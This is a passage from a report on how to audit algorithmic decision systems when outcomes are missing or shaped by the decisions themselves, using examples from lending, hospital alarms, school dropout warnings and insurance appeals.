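The lender should also keep following each cohort after the waiting period ends, because people who know the deadline can push bad outcomes past it. US colleges can lose access to federal student aid if too many of their borrowers default within three years of starting repayment. GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2018) found that some colleges hired consultants who encouraged borrowers with overdue payments to postpone them. This helped borrowers avoid default in the short term, but raised their costs and made the three-year default rate less useful. GAO suggested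 that Congress consider changing the calculation to account for long postponements.

Frequent software updates make this harder. If the lender replaces its software every six months, each version will be gone before the auditor has a good chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The auditor can still judge the old version later by its loans, but the result will apply to the new version only to the extent that both would approve the same people. An auditor can run both versions on the same applications to find out how often they agree, and treat the loans on which they differ as decisions by a new system with no track record.

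## Auditing when the decision changes the outcome

Even when every outcome has arrived, an auditor may misread them because the decisions helped produce them. This can happen in three ways.

A decision can change what happens to the person it concerns, for example when an alarm leads to treatment or a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default. Deploying a system can also change the people it assesses. If applicants learn that a lender's software favours people with few open credit lines, some will close credit lines before applying, whether or not that makes them more likely to repay.

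The system can also change which events enter the records. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, and the police record 10% of offences under normal patrols and 20% under double patrols. If software sends the extra patrols to one district, the police will record 200 offences there and 100 in the other, which will seem to confirm that the first district is twice as dangerous. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Performative Prediction* that patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the count. An auditor cannot separate the two effects using police records alone, and so needs a measurement that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

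### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's software estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of deteriorating, and 200 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000, which halves the risk, so 100 deteriorate. The software correctly predicted the risk without treatment, but an auditor who compares its predictions with the records will find them twice as high as the recorded rate. A prediction is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome.

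Retraining the model on recent records, the usual response to inaccuracy, would do harm here. The retrained model gives the same kind of patient a 10% risk. If doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 15%, they stop treating this group, and 200 of the next 1,000 deteriorate. Retraining on those records restores the 20% prediction, doctors resume treatment, and the cycle repeats. Each time doctors stop treating the group, treatment would have protected 100 of the 200 patients who deteriorate.

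A successful warning can also make a model look worse at ranking patients, because treatment brings high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) suggest in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this may have affected tests of the sepsis alarm that missed 67% of cases. An alarm that caught 50 of every 100 cases would appear to miss 67% if treatment prevented half of those 50, since the records would contain 50 missed cases and 25 caught ones. But that would be a large effect, and doctors would have to have acted on the alarms, so the alarm may simply have been poor.

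### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps cause the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, to spare the others its side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital doesn't treat them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these are the patients it would have helped. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

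| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alive at six months if the hospital treats everyone | 600 | 400 |
| Alive at six months if it treats only slow-growing tumours | 600 | 200 |

The new policy leads to 200 more deaths, but the model seems better because its score on the ranking measure used in the ECG study rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

An auditor who also checked the probabilities would notice a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them lived. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new version will correctly predict 20%. The hospital's new records will then show no sign of the loss, because no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy.

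Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in ranking means in a simple case, where a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now decides whom to treat based on one yes-or-no fact about each patient.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat patients with | If ranking improves, the model was | If ranking worsens, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated no one | a high risk of a bad outcome | harmful | beneficial |
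| Treated everyone | a high risk of a bad outcome | beneficial | harmful |
| Treated no one | a high chance of a good outcome | beneficial | harmful |
| Treated everyone | a high chance of a good outcome | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row, so an auditor can't interpret a change in accuracy without knowing which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now.

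In the same setting, they prove that if a model's probabilities are right both before and after deployment, the model has made no useful difference. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or treatment has no effect on the patients whose treatment changed. Stable accuracy, which a monitoring team would normally welcome, is then a sign that the model isn't helping. The proof does not cover hospitals that, like most, already treated some patients and not others.

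### Deaths after doctors withdraw life support

Self-fulfilling predictions are a particular worry after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one hospital, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest. Small panels drawn from 38 experts reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

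Every expert put the chance of recovery below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the other 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. Every expert put it below 10% in 86% of cases. Records that count all these deaths as failures to recover are therefore probably right about most of the patients and wrong about some. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those elsewhere.

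*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses these estimates to test prediction models. Its data include 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with only expert estimates. The table compares three versions of a neural network, each trained with a different weight on the expert estimates. Squared error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

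| Weight on expert estimates | Ranking, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

If an audit measured only how well the three models ranked patients with known outcomes, they would look equally good. But the model that did not use the experts' opinions gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did, probably because 68% of the patients it learned from had recovered. The model that matched the experts most closely did so partly by lowering its predictions for everyone, and its probabilities for patients with known outcomes were worse than a guess of 50%. Agreement with the experts also does not guarantee accuracy, since they may share the treating doctors' pessimism. The simplest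 alternative, recording every such death as a failure to recover, is worse still, because a model trained on those records mostly learns when doctors withdraw care.

### Retraining and stable points

Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Their framework describes what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the mix of cases and outcomes that results from using it. Repeated retraining follows the rule

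θ(next) = the settings with the lowest average loss on cases from D(θ(current))

Here "loss" means prediction error, not the harm of wrong decisions. A model is at a stable point if retraining returns the same model, so its predictions are the best available for the outcomes it produces.

In the hospital example, the 15% cut-off kept retraining from ever settling. Suppose instead that doctors treat patients more intensively as the predicted risk rises, so that

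actual risk = 20% − s × predicted risk

If s = 0.5, a prediction of 20% leads to an actual risk of 10%, as before. As the model is repeatedly retrained, its prediction changes to 10%, 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and eventually settles at 13.3%. If s = 1, the predictions alternate between 20% and 0% forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

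The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The slope of the loss must change at a rate of at least γ as the settings move (strong convexity), and at most β as the settings or the data move (smoothness). In the hospital example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is s, so the condition is s < 1. If any of the requirements fails, retraining may never converge.

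A cut-off violates the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can switch a patient from treatment to no treatment. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that there may then be no stable point. Lenders, courts and hospitals often use cut-offs, so the guarantee does not apply to many systems an auditor will examine. The same paper describes a partial solution, which Farina and Perdomo recently proved. With a suitable learning method, picking at random among the successive models is approximately stable on average, however people respond to them.

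Stability also doesn't show that people are doing well. At the hospital's stable point, 133 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, compared with 100 under the original model, whose predictions looked too high by a factor of two. Or suppose a group of borrowers would default at 4% on the cheapest loans, but a lender charges higher interest rates to borrowers with higher predicted risk, so the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. Retraining settles on a predicted rate of 8%, which is exactly right, but the higher interest rates cause half of the defaults.

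Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error can make this worse. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with illustrative numbers, a group has a 60% chance of some outcome, and a prediction above 50% raises that chance by a quarter of the excess. At the stable point, the model predicts 63.3%, which matches the actual chance. But the model with the lowest squared error predicts 70%, which raises the actual chance to only 65%. Its error is lower because the higher prediction moves the chance further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the model with the highest prediction error.

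### Retraining on approved cases alone

These results assume that the organisation sees every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* how retraining can fail when outcomes are known only for approved cases. In their example, 10% of applicants are type A and 90% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single setting, θ, which cannot be negative. A higher θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for type A and lowers it equally for type B. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

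If the lender saw all outcomes, the best value of θ would be zero, because a higher value would improve the predictions for 10% of applicants and worsen them for 90%. The model would give both types a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender would approve everyone. But if θ starts above zero, the lender approves only type A. All of them repay, so retraining pushes θ to the highest value allowed. If that value is 5, the model gives type A a 99.3% chance of repaying and type B a 0.7% chance. The lender then keeps denying 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

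The gap between this model and the true stable point is as wide as the range of settings allows, so it can be arbitrarily large. Nobody's behaviour changes in the example, so selection alone causes the failure, as in the proof by Kilbertus and colleagues about lenders that start out too strict. The model is unusually rigid, since it can't favour both types at once, but a more flexible one would still have no repayment records for type B.

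The researchers' remedy, robust retraining, keeps denied applicants in the calculation. The lender sets a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each kind of denied applicant. Retraining then uses the real outcomes of approved applicants, and for denied ones a penalty at least as large as the worst expected error within that range. The models may not settle down, but if retraining with every outcome would satisfy the convergence condition, their distance from the stable point is eventually at most

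κ / (1 − εβ/γ)

where κ is the largest gap that the missing outcomes can cause in one round of retraining. The bound on κ shrinks as the lender denies fewer people or narrows the ranges.

The remedy only partly works for the two types if the lender knows nothing about type B and uses a range of 0% to 100%. θ falls to about 0.1, and the predictions become 53% for type A and 47% for type B. This is much closer to the stable point, but 47% is still below the cut-off, so the lender still denies everyone in type B. If the lender knew that more than about 11% of type B would repay, the same method would return θ to zero and the lender would approve everyone. It could establish this with 95% confidence by approving two type B loans at random, if both were repaid.

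Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the ranges by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. If one kind of approved applicant repays 80% of the time, and the chance changes by at most 15 points per unit of difference between applicants, then denied applicants one unit away repay between 65% and 95% of the time. In a lending simulation, the average range shrank to about 8 points, and the model performed nearly as well as one retrained on all outcomes. However, in the main tests the researchers assumed that the lender knew the limit on how quickly the chance of repayment could change. A lender cannot learn this limit beyond a cut-off from records of approved applicants, so in a further test the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

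The same researchers show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) that an audit of approved cases can also miss unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 90% of the men who would repay and 50% of the women who would. An audit that looks only at approved applicants can't find this gap, because both approval rates are 100% in that group.

### Predicting the outcome under a stated decision

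The hospital's 20% and 10% are both correct, but one is the risk without treatment and the other is the risk with it. A model that predicts "risk" without specifying the treatment mixes them up. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a particular treatment, so that doctors can compare a patient's risk with and without it.

The auditor then checks each prediction only against patients who were treated, or left untreated, as it assumes. The 100 deteriorations among 1,000 treated patients support the predicted 10% risk with treatment, but they are not evidence against the predicted 20% risk without it. Checking the 20% requires similar untreated patients and the assumption of selection on recorded facts. The auditor also needs hospital records of who was treated and when to tell the two groups apart.

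### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Cut-offs make retraining unstable, but they also help auditors. People who score just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the different decisions. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. It labels a student high risk if the estimate plus a margin of about 3 percentage points is below 78.5%, so a student at 75.4% is usually labeled high risk and one at 75.6% moderate risk. The state advises schools to help high-risk students first, so the label should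 make those students more likely to finish on time than the system predicted.

The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. It is much less clear whether the labels helped anyone.

| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
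|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

The study had outcomes for about 215,000 students, but each comparison could include only students within a point of a cut-off. The results are consistent with either a useful effect or no effect.

The system was too pessimistic. White students with scores of around 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Most of this 45-point gap is probably error in the model. Extra help from schools could in principle produce such a gap, but the effects estimated from the cut-off comparison are far too small to account for it, unless the help worked much better for students far from the cut-off.

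The researchers doubt that individual scores are needed. The 11% of students who scored lowest on the researchers' own model had a graduation rate of 61%. A model that used only facts about schools and districts picked out a group with a rate of 68%, and the researchers argue that helping this group would do about as much good.

A cut-off comparison measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. It also compares one label with another, so it doesn't measure the difference between schools with the system and schools without it. The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, or if staff can move people across the cut-off.

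Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off requires outcomes for both groups. Schools know whether every student graduated, but a lender has no repayment records for applicants below its approval cut-off. The lender can instead compare borrowers on either side of a score at which its interest rate changes. If 8% of borrowers just on the higher-rate side default, compared with 6% just on the lower-rate side, the higher rate causes about two extra defaults per 100 such borrowers.

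### Holding out a random group

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence, and it covers people far from any cut-off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers can use the model and the rest cannot. The auditor then compares the two groups' patient outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

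An organisation can also keep a small random group outside the system permanently. The lender whose prices cause defaults could offer its cheapest rate to a random 5% of the borrowers it would normally charge more. If 4% of this group default and 8% of the others do, the higher prices cause half of the others' defaults. Retraining on the random group would also keep the model's estimate at 4% rather than letting it rise to 8%. The lender's holdout can only help the people in it, but a hospital that withheld treatment from 50 of its 1,000 flagged patients would expect five extra deteriorations.

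Holding out individuals misses some effects. If applicants everywhere have closed credit lines because of the lender's published criteria, those in the random group have too. To measure that change, the lender would have to introduce the software at some branches and not others, with the two groups of branches serving different communities. In the police example, the equivalent is sending some patrols to randomly chosen places, much as a tax agency examines some returns at random.

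### Whether one particular decision was wrong

These methods estimate averages over groups, but a person harmed by a decision usually wants to know about their own case. The data may not contain the answer, because only one of each person's potential outcomes happens.

Suppose a large, perfectly run trial finds that 10 of every 100 treated patients deteriorate, compared with 20 of every 100 untreated ones. This result is consistent with treatment protecting 10 patients in every 100 and harming none, or protecting 20 and harming 10. So of the 20 untreated patients who deteriorated, between 10 and 20 would not have deteriorated with treatment. Without more information about a particular patient among those 20, the chance that treatment would have prevented the deterioration is between 50% and 100%. A larger trial would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

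For a loan, only the outcome under approval is in doubt. If a lender approves similar applicants at random and 30% default, it still cannot tell whether a particular applicant it denied would have defaulted. Lending to that person now would not show this, because their circumstances may have changed. Whether they would repay may not even have been determined on the day of the decision, if it depended on whether they lost a job a year later. Experts cannot reliably judge what would have happened either. In the cardiac arrest study, they had brain scans and detailed case histories, and still often disagreed about whether a patient had even a 1% chance.

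An auditor can still ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the officer could have known. The threshold from the bail trial, ℓ/(1 + ℓ), also applies here. When ℓ = 0.25, denial does less expected harm than approval if the risk of default is above 20%. It was therefore reasonable to deny an applicant with a 30% risk but not one with a 10% risk, regardless of whether either would have repaid.

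## Using appeals, overrides and expert spot checks in place of outcomes

When auditors cannot learn how a case would have turned out, they can still ask whether someone else would have decided it the same way. Organisations often collect these second opinions, when customers appeal, when staff override software, and when senior staff re-check a few files. How much a second opinion can settle depends on the decision. A careful expert can often tell from the file whether a health plan covers a treatment, because that depends on the plan's rules and the patient's condition at the time. With a refused loan, an expert can judge only whether the refusal was reasonable.

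### Appeals

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 1,000 of the denials, and 800 of those appeals succeed. The 80% overturn rate applies only to the denials that were appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, nobody reviewed the other 9,000 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if none of those 9,000 were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

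Where the true figure lies depends on who appeals. Let k be the appeal rate among wrongly denied patients divided by the rate among rightly denied ones. Then

odds that a denial was wrong = odds that an appealed denial was wrong / k

An overturn rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 among appealed denials. The table shows four situations that would all produce it.

| Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | k | Share of all denials that were wrong |
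|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 9,000 | 36 | 10% |
| 800 of 5,000 | 200 of 5,000 | 4 | 50% |
| 800 of 8,000 | 200 of 2,000 | 1 | 80% |
| 800 of 9,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.44 | 90% |

People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which pushes k above 1, but the patients who most need the care may be too ill to appeal, which pushes it down.

The figures in the example are close to the real ones for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers require doctors to get approval in advance for many expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore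 reversed about 9% of their denials, but the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

That range still assumes that each appeal decision shows whether the original denial was correct. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean only that the original request lacked the required documents. In that case, the denial may have been correct given the documents the insurer had. Some of the denials upheld on appeal may also have been wrong, since the insurers decided these appeals themselves.

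Overturn rates are no better for ranking insurers. The rate was 51.0% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 95.5% at Centene, but Kaiser's lower rate doesn't show that a smaller share of its denials were wrong. Only 1.6% of its denials led to an appeal, so between 1% and 99% of all its denials could have been wrong. Trends in appeals don't measure trends in errors either. The share of denials that led to an appeal rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, so insurers would have reversed a larger share of their denials even if they were making the same mistakes.

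Some bills in Congress would penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often. An insurer could lower its rate by making fewer wrong denials, by rejecting more appeals, or by encouraging appeals that are bound to fail. Re-examining a random sample of the denials nobody appealed would give a better measure. In the invented example, suppose experts review 200 of the 9,000 unappealed denials and find that 30 were wrong. That implies about 1,350 wrong denials among the 9,000. Adding the 800 overturned on appeal brings the total to 21.5% of all denials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 27%.

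Complaints have the same weakness as appeals, and usually nobody decides whether they were justified. They can still alert an auditor to kinds of error the auditor had not thought to look for, because a single well-documented complaint can prove that an error occurs. Auditors learn little about false approvals from either source, since people seldom contest a decision in their favour.

### A disputed error rate of 90%

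A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group uses an overturn rate as evidence of an algorithm's error rate. The company's nH Predict program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by patients and the estates of deceased patients, alleges that UnitedHealth used the program to cut off payment for care despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. As support, the complaint alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal judges.

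The complaint also puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%. That figure comes from a study of plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, and KFF's 11.5% suggests it is much too low for Medicare Advantage. But if both of the complaint's figures were right, successful appeals would have shown fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials to be wrong, and almost none of the other denials would have been re-examined.

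A share of denials is also different from a share of predictions. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests for advance approval in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers that KFF compared. Even if every denial had been wrong, wrong denials would have made up only 12.8% of its decisions on those requests. An error rate for nH Predict would have to include the cases in which its estimate led the insurer to pay.

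UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations and objects that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than UnitedHealth's own plans. The court had not certified the case as a class action when the company filed that answer in September 2026. The figure has spread anyway, and Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, responds to a social media post from that month that presented the 90% error rate as breaking news.

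UnitedHealth may hold better evidence. Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a magistrate judge ordered the company in March 2026 to produce a wide range of documents. Records showing which decisions relied on the program would let doctors re-examine a random sample of those decisions, including ones patients did not appeal.

### Overrides

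The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies this too. A company that did this would have a very low override rate even if its software were bad.

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people reject. It measures how often the two disagree, and either of them may be wrong. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. Then

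override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

One observed number cannot determine three unknowns. In each row of the next table, a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50.

| Wrong recommendations | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right recommendations the reviewer rejects | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

The reviewer makes the decisions worse in the first row, corrects every error in the second, and misses most of the errors in the third. Similarly, the mid-Atlantic bail judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did not.

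An organisation can estimate c and f by planting test cases. It mixes old files whose right answer it knows into a reviewer's ordinary work, some with a wrong recommendation attached and some with a right one, and makes sure that nobody acts on the results. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the planted errors and reject 2% of the planted right answers, while overriding 5% of real recommendations. Rearranging the formula gives

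e = (override rate − f) / (c − f) = (5% − 2%) / (60% − 2%) = 5.2%

Review then leaves about 4% of decisions wrong, so it removes less than a quarter of the errors. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If real errors are harder to spot, c is lower than 60%, and the system makes more errors than estimated.

A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. The software may have deteriorated, a different kind of case may be arriving, or a new manager may have told staff to work faster.

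### Random expert re-review

People choose which decisions to appeal or override, and they have reasons for their choices. In a random re-review, the auditor instead lists every decision made in a period, including approvals and denials that nobody contested, and draws a random sample. The auditor can sample some groups, such as denials of urgent care, at a higher rate, as long as the results are weighted to account for it.

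The expert should decide each case before learning what the system decided. People who see an answer first tend to look for reasons to accept it, so the auditor should hide the system's recommendation and score, the letter to the customer and any record of an appeal. The auditor should also mix approvals with denials, because an expert who receives only denials knows the system's answer without seeing it. Later events should be hidden too, such as the deaths that the experts in the cardiac arrest study knew about.

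Some cases should go to two experts working separately. If the experts disagree with each other in 8% of cases and with the system in 9%, most of the system's apparent errors may be matters on which competent people differ. Experts who often agree can still be wrong, though, and an organisation often has little to check them against. *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2025) addresses how to measure experts' accuracy when true answers are scarce.

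The experts' mistakes matter most when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the expert, independently, in 2%. They will disagree in about 3% of cases, and the expert will be wrong in about two-thirds of those. A second expert should therefore examine every apparent error before the auditor counts it.

### How little a clean sample proves

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean reviews is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean reviews are only just enough to rule out a 1% error rate at the usual 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.9% would still be plausible. After n clean reviews, the error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n.

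| Reviews with no error found | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors that would mean per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Many organisations check a small number of files each week. At an error rate of 1%, a weekly sample of 20 has an 18% chance of containing an error, so a manager will see a clean report in about four weeks out of five. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the chance that the sample contains an error rises only to 33%. An auditor needs roughly 1,200 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, which would take more than a year at 20 a week. Auditors should at least combine the weekly results, because one week's sample is too small to show much.

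Concentrating reviews on suspicious cases finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 decisions were close calls, with an error rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 have an error rate of 0.2%. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about two errors, while a sample of 200 close calls and 100 other cases would contain about 12. But even if reviewers found no errors in those 100 other cases, the error rate among all 9,000 could still be nearly 3%. That would be about 265 errors, more than four times the 60 among the close calls. Targeted checks help find errors to fix, but the auditor needs a large sample of ordinary cases to show that errors are rare overall.

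### Combining a few expert reviews with many machine judgements

Expert time limits the size of these samples, but software can read every file. Prediction-powered inference uses machine judgements on all cases and corrects them with a random sample that experts have also judged:

estimated error rate = average machine judgement over all cases + average of (expert judgement − machine judgement) over the sample

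A judgement is 1 if the decision looks wrong and 0 if it looks right. The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator for missing repayments, which used prediction errors on approved loans to correct its predictions. Here the auditor draws the sample at random, so the formula needs no assumptions about why only some cases were checked.

Suppose a language model reads the files of 10,000 denials and labels 1,500 of them (15%) as wrong. Experts review 400 at random without seeing the model's labels.

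| In the sample of 400 | Experts find the denial wrong | Experts find it right |
|---|---|---|
| Model judged it wrong | 46 | 22 |
| Model judged it right | 8 | 324 |

The experts found 54 wrong denials and the model flagged 68, so the correction is −14/400, or −3.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 15% to 11.5%. The experts' reviews alone would have given 54/400, or 13.5%. The corrected estimate is lower because it adjusts for the sample, which by chance contained too many cases that the model had flagged (17% instead of 15%).

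The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the experts alone. Without the model, experts would have had to review about 630 cases to match that precision. The benefit grows with the model's accuracy. If the model and the experts had disagreed on only 10 of the 400 cases, five in each direction, the result would have been as precise as nearly 1,900 expert reviews. With a poor model, the combined estimate can be less precise than the experts' reviews alone. To avoid this, the auditor can multiply the machine judgements by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, using a low weight when those judgements help little.

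Rare errors are still hard to estimate. If the model and the experts agree on all 400 sampled cases, the usual calculation gives a margin of error of zero, which is too small. The rule for clean samples also applies to disagreements, so the model and the experts could still disagree on up to about 0.75% of all cases.

The correction removes the model's bias but not the experts'. The formula estimates the share of denials that these experts would call wrong if they read all 10,000 files. If they overlook one in five wrong denials and never call a correct denial wrong, the estimate of 11.5% should be 14.4%. Adding machine judgements makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 14.4%. A model that learned from the same experts' past decisions may make their bias harder to notice, because it will make the same mistakes and agree with them closely.

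### Treating agreement among experts as the outcome

Experts' past decisions can also fill in missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) develops this idea with records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there receive more than 15,000 calls a year and decide which reports to investigate. The county's records show whether the child in an investigated report was living away from home within two years, but that outcome is missing for reports the workers screen out.

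Reweighting cannot correct this where workers almost never investigate, because there are too few comparable investigated cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers are most likely to be right in these cases. Their method first trains a model to predict the workers' decisions. Where the predicted chance of investigation is below 5%, the method treats the workers' judgement as correct and records the outcome as "no placement". It does not fill in outcomes for reports on which workers differ. It then trains a second model to predict placements, using both the filled-in and the real outcomes.

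On the real records, which covered 47,305 children, the method did not improve the overall ranking of cases, probably because the workers screened out few reports with that much consistency. It worked much better on partly artificial data in which every screened-out report was harmless. On those data, a model trained only on real outcomes gave misleading scores to reports that workers would confidently have dismissed. Testing the model on data that included the filled-in outcomes revealed this fault, but testing it on investigated cases did not. Because the artificial data were built so that the workers were right, this result shows what the method can do with reliable experts, not whether the hotline's workers were reliable.

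Decisions may be predictable because one worker handled all the reports of some kind, so predictability does not always show that several people agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops the method further and reports gains in precision, the share of flagged cases that prove to be genuine, on 46,544 hotline referrals. Its later journal version estimates agreement even when only one expert assessed each case. It uses influence functions, which measure how much a model's prediction would change if particular past decisions counted for more or less. A prediction that depends mostly on one worker's decisions is poor evidence of a consensus. In clinical simulations and on the child-welfare data, combining consistent decisions with recorded outcomes gave better predictions than using either alone.

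The method fails when experts agree because they share a bias. When the 2021 version simulated this, the ranking score was 0.602 instead of 0.795. Suppose hotline workers wrongly believe that reports about a certain kind of family are harmless, and screen out 980 of every 1,000. If 100 of those 980 children would have been placed away from home, the method still records all 980 as safe. Software trained on these records will repeat the mistake, and so will an audit that uses them, as with the untested women recorded as healthy.

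If a model trained only on real outcomes rates these families as risky and the workers consistently dismiss them, at least one is mistaken, but the disagreement cannot show which. The 20 reports that workers did investigate provide some evidence, though they may have been the most alarming ones. Investigating a small random share of the reports that workers would screen out would provide much better evidence.

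People may also make the same decision because a rule requires it. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of defendants whom every judge detains because the law makes them ineligible for bail. This agreement shows that judges follow the law, but it is not evidence that each defendant would have offended if released.

The method has a further problem with loans, because a denial is not a prediction that the applicant will default. When the cost ratio ℓ is 0.25, an officer should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, so officers could unanimously and correctly refuse a group in which most people would have repaid. Suppose 1,500 of the 4,000 denied applicants in the loan book belong to a group that officers almost always refuse. Recording all 1,500 as defaulters would raise the lowest possible default rate for the 10,000 applicants from 3% to 18%. If the auditor assumes only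 that the officers were right to put the group's risk above 20%, the lowest possible rate is 6%.

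## Deciding whether outcome monitoring can replace individual review

Individual review doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes, because neither a reviewer who checks a loan refusal before it takes effect nor an auditor who examines it afterwards can see whether the applicant would have repaid. But review and outcome monitoring find different mistakes. A reviewer may notice that the software has read a monthly income as an annual one, and can correct the decision before it harms anyone. Repayment records usually won't reveal such errors unless they are common. The records can show that people in a certain trade now default twice as often as they used to, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice because no single file shows it.

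### The case for dropping individual review

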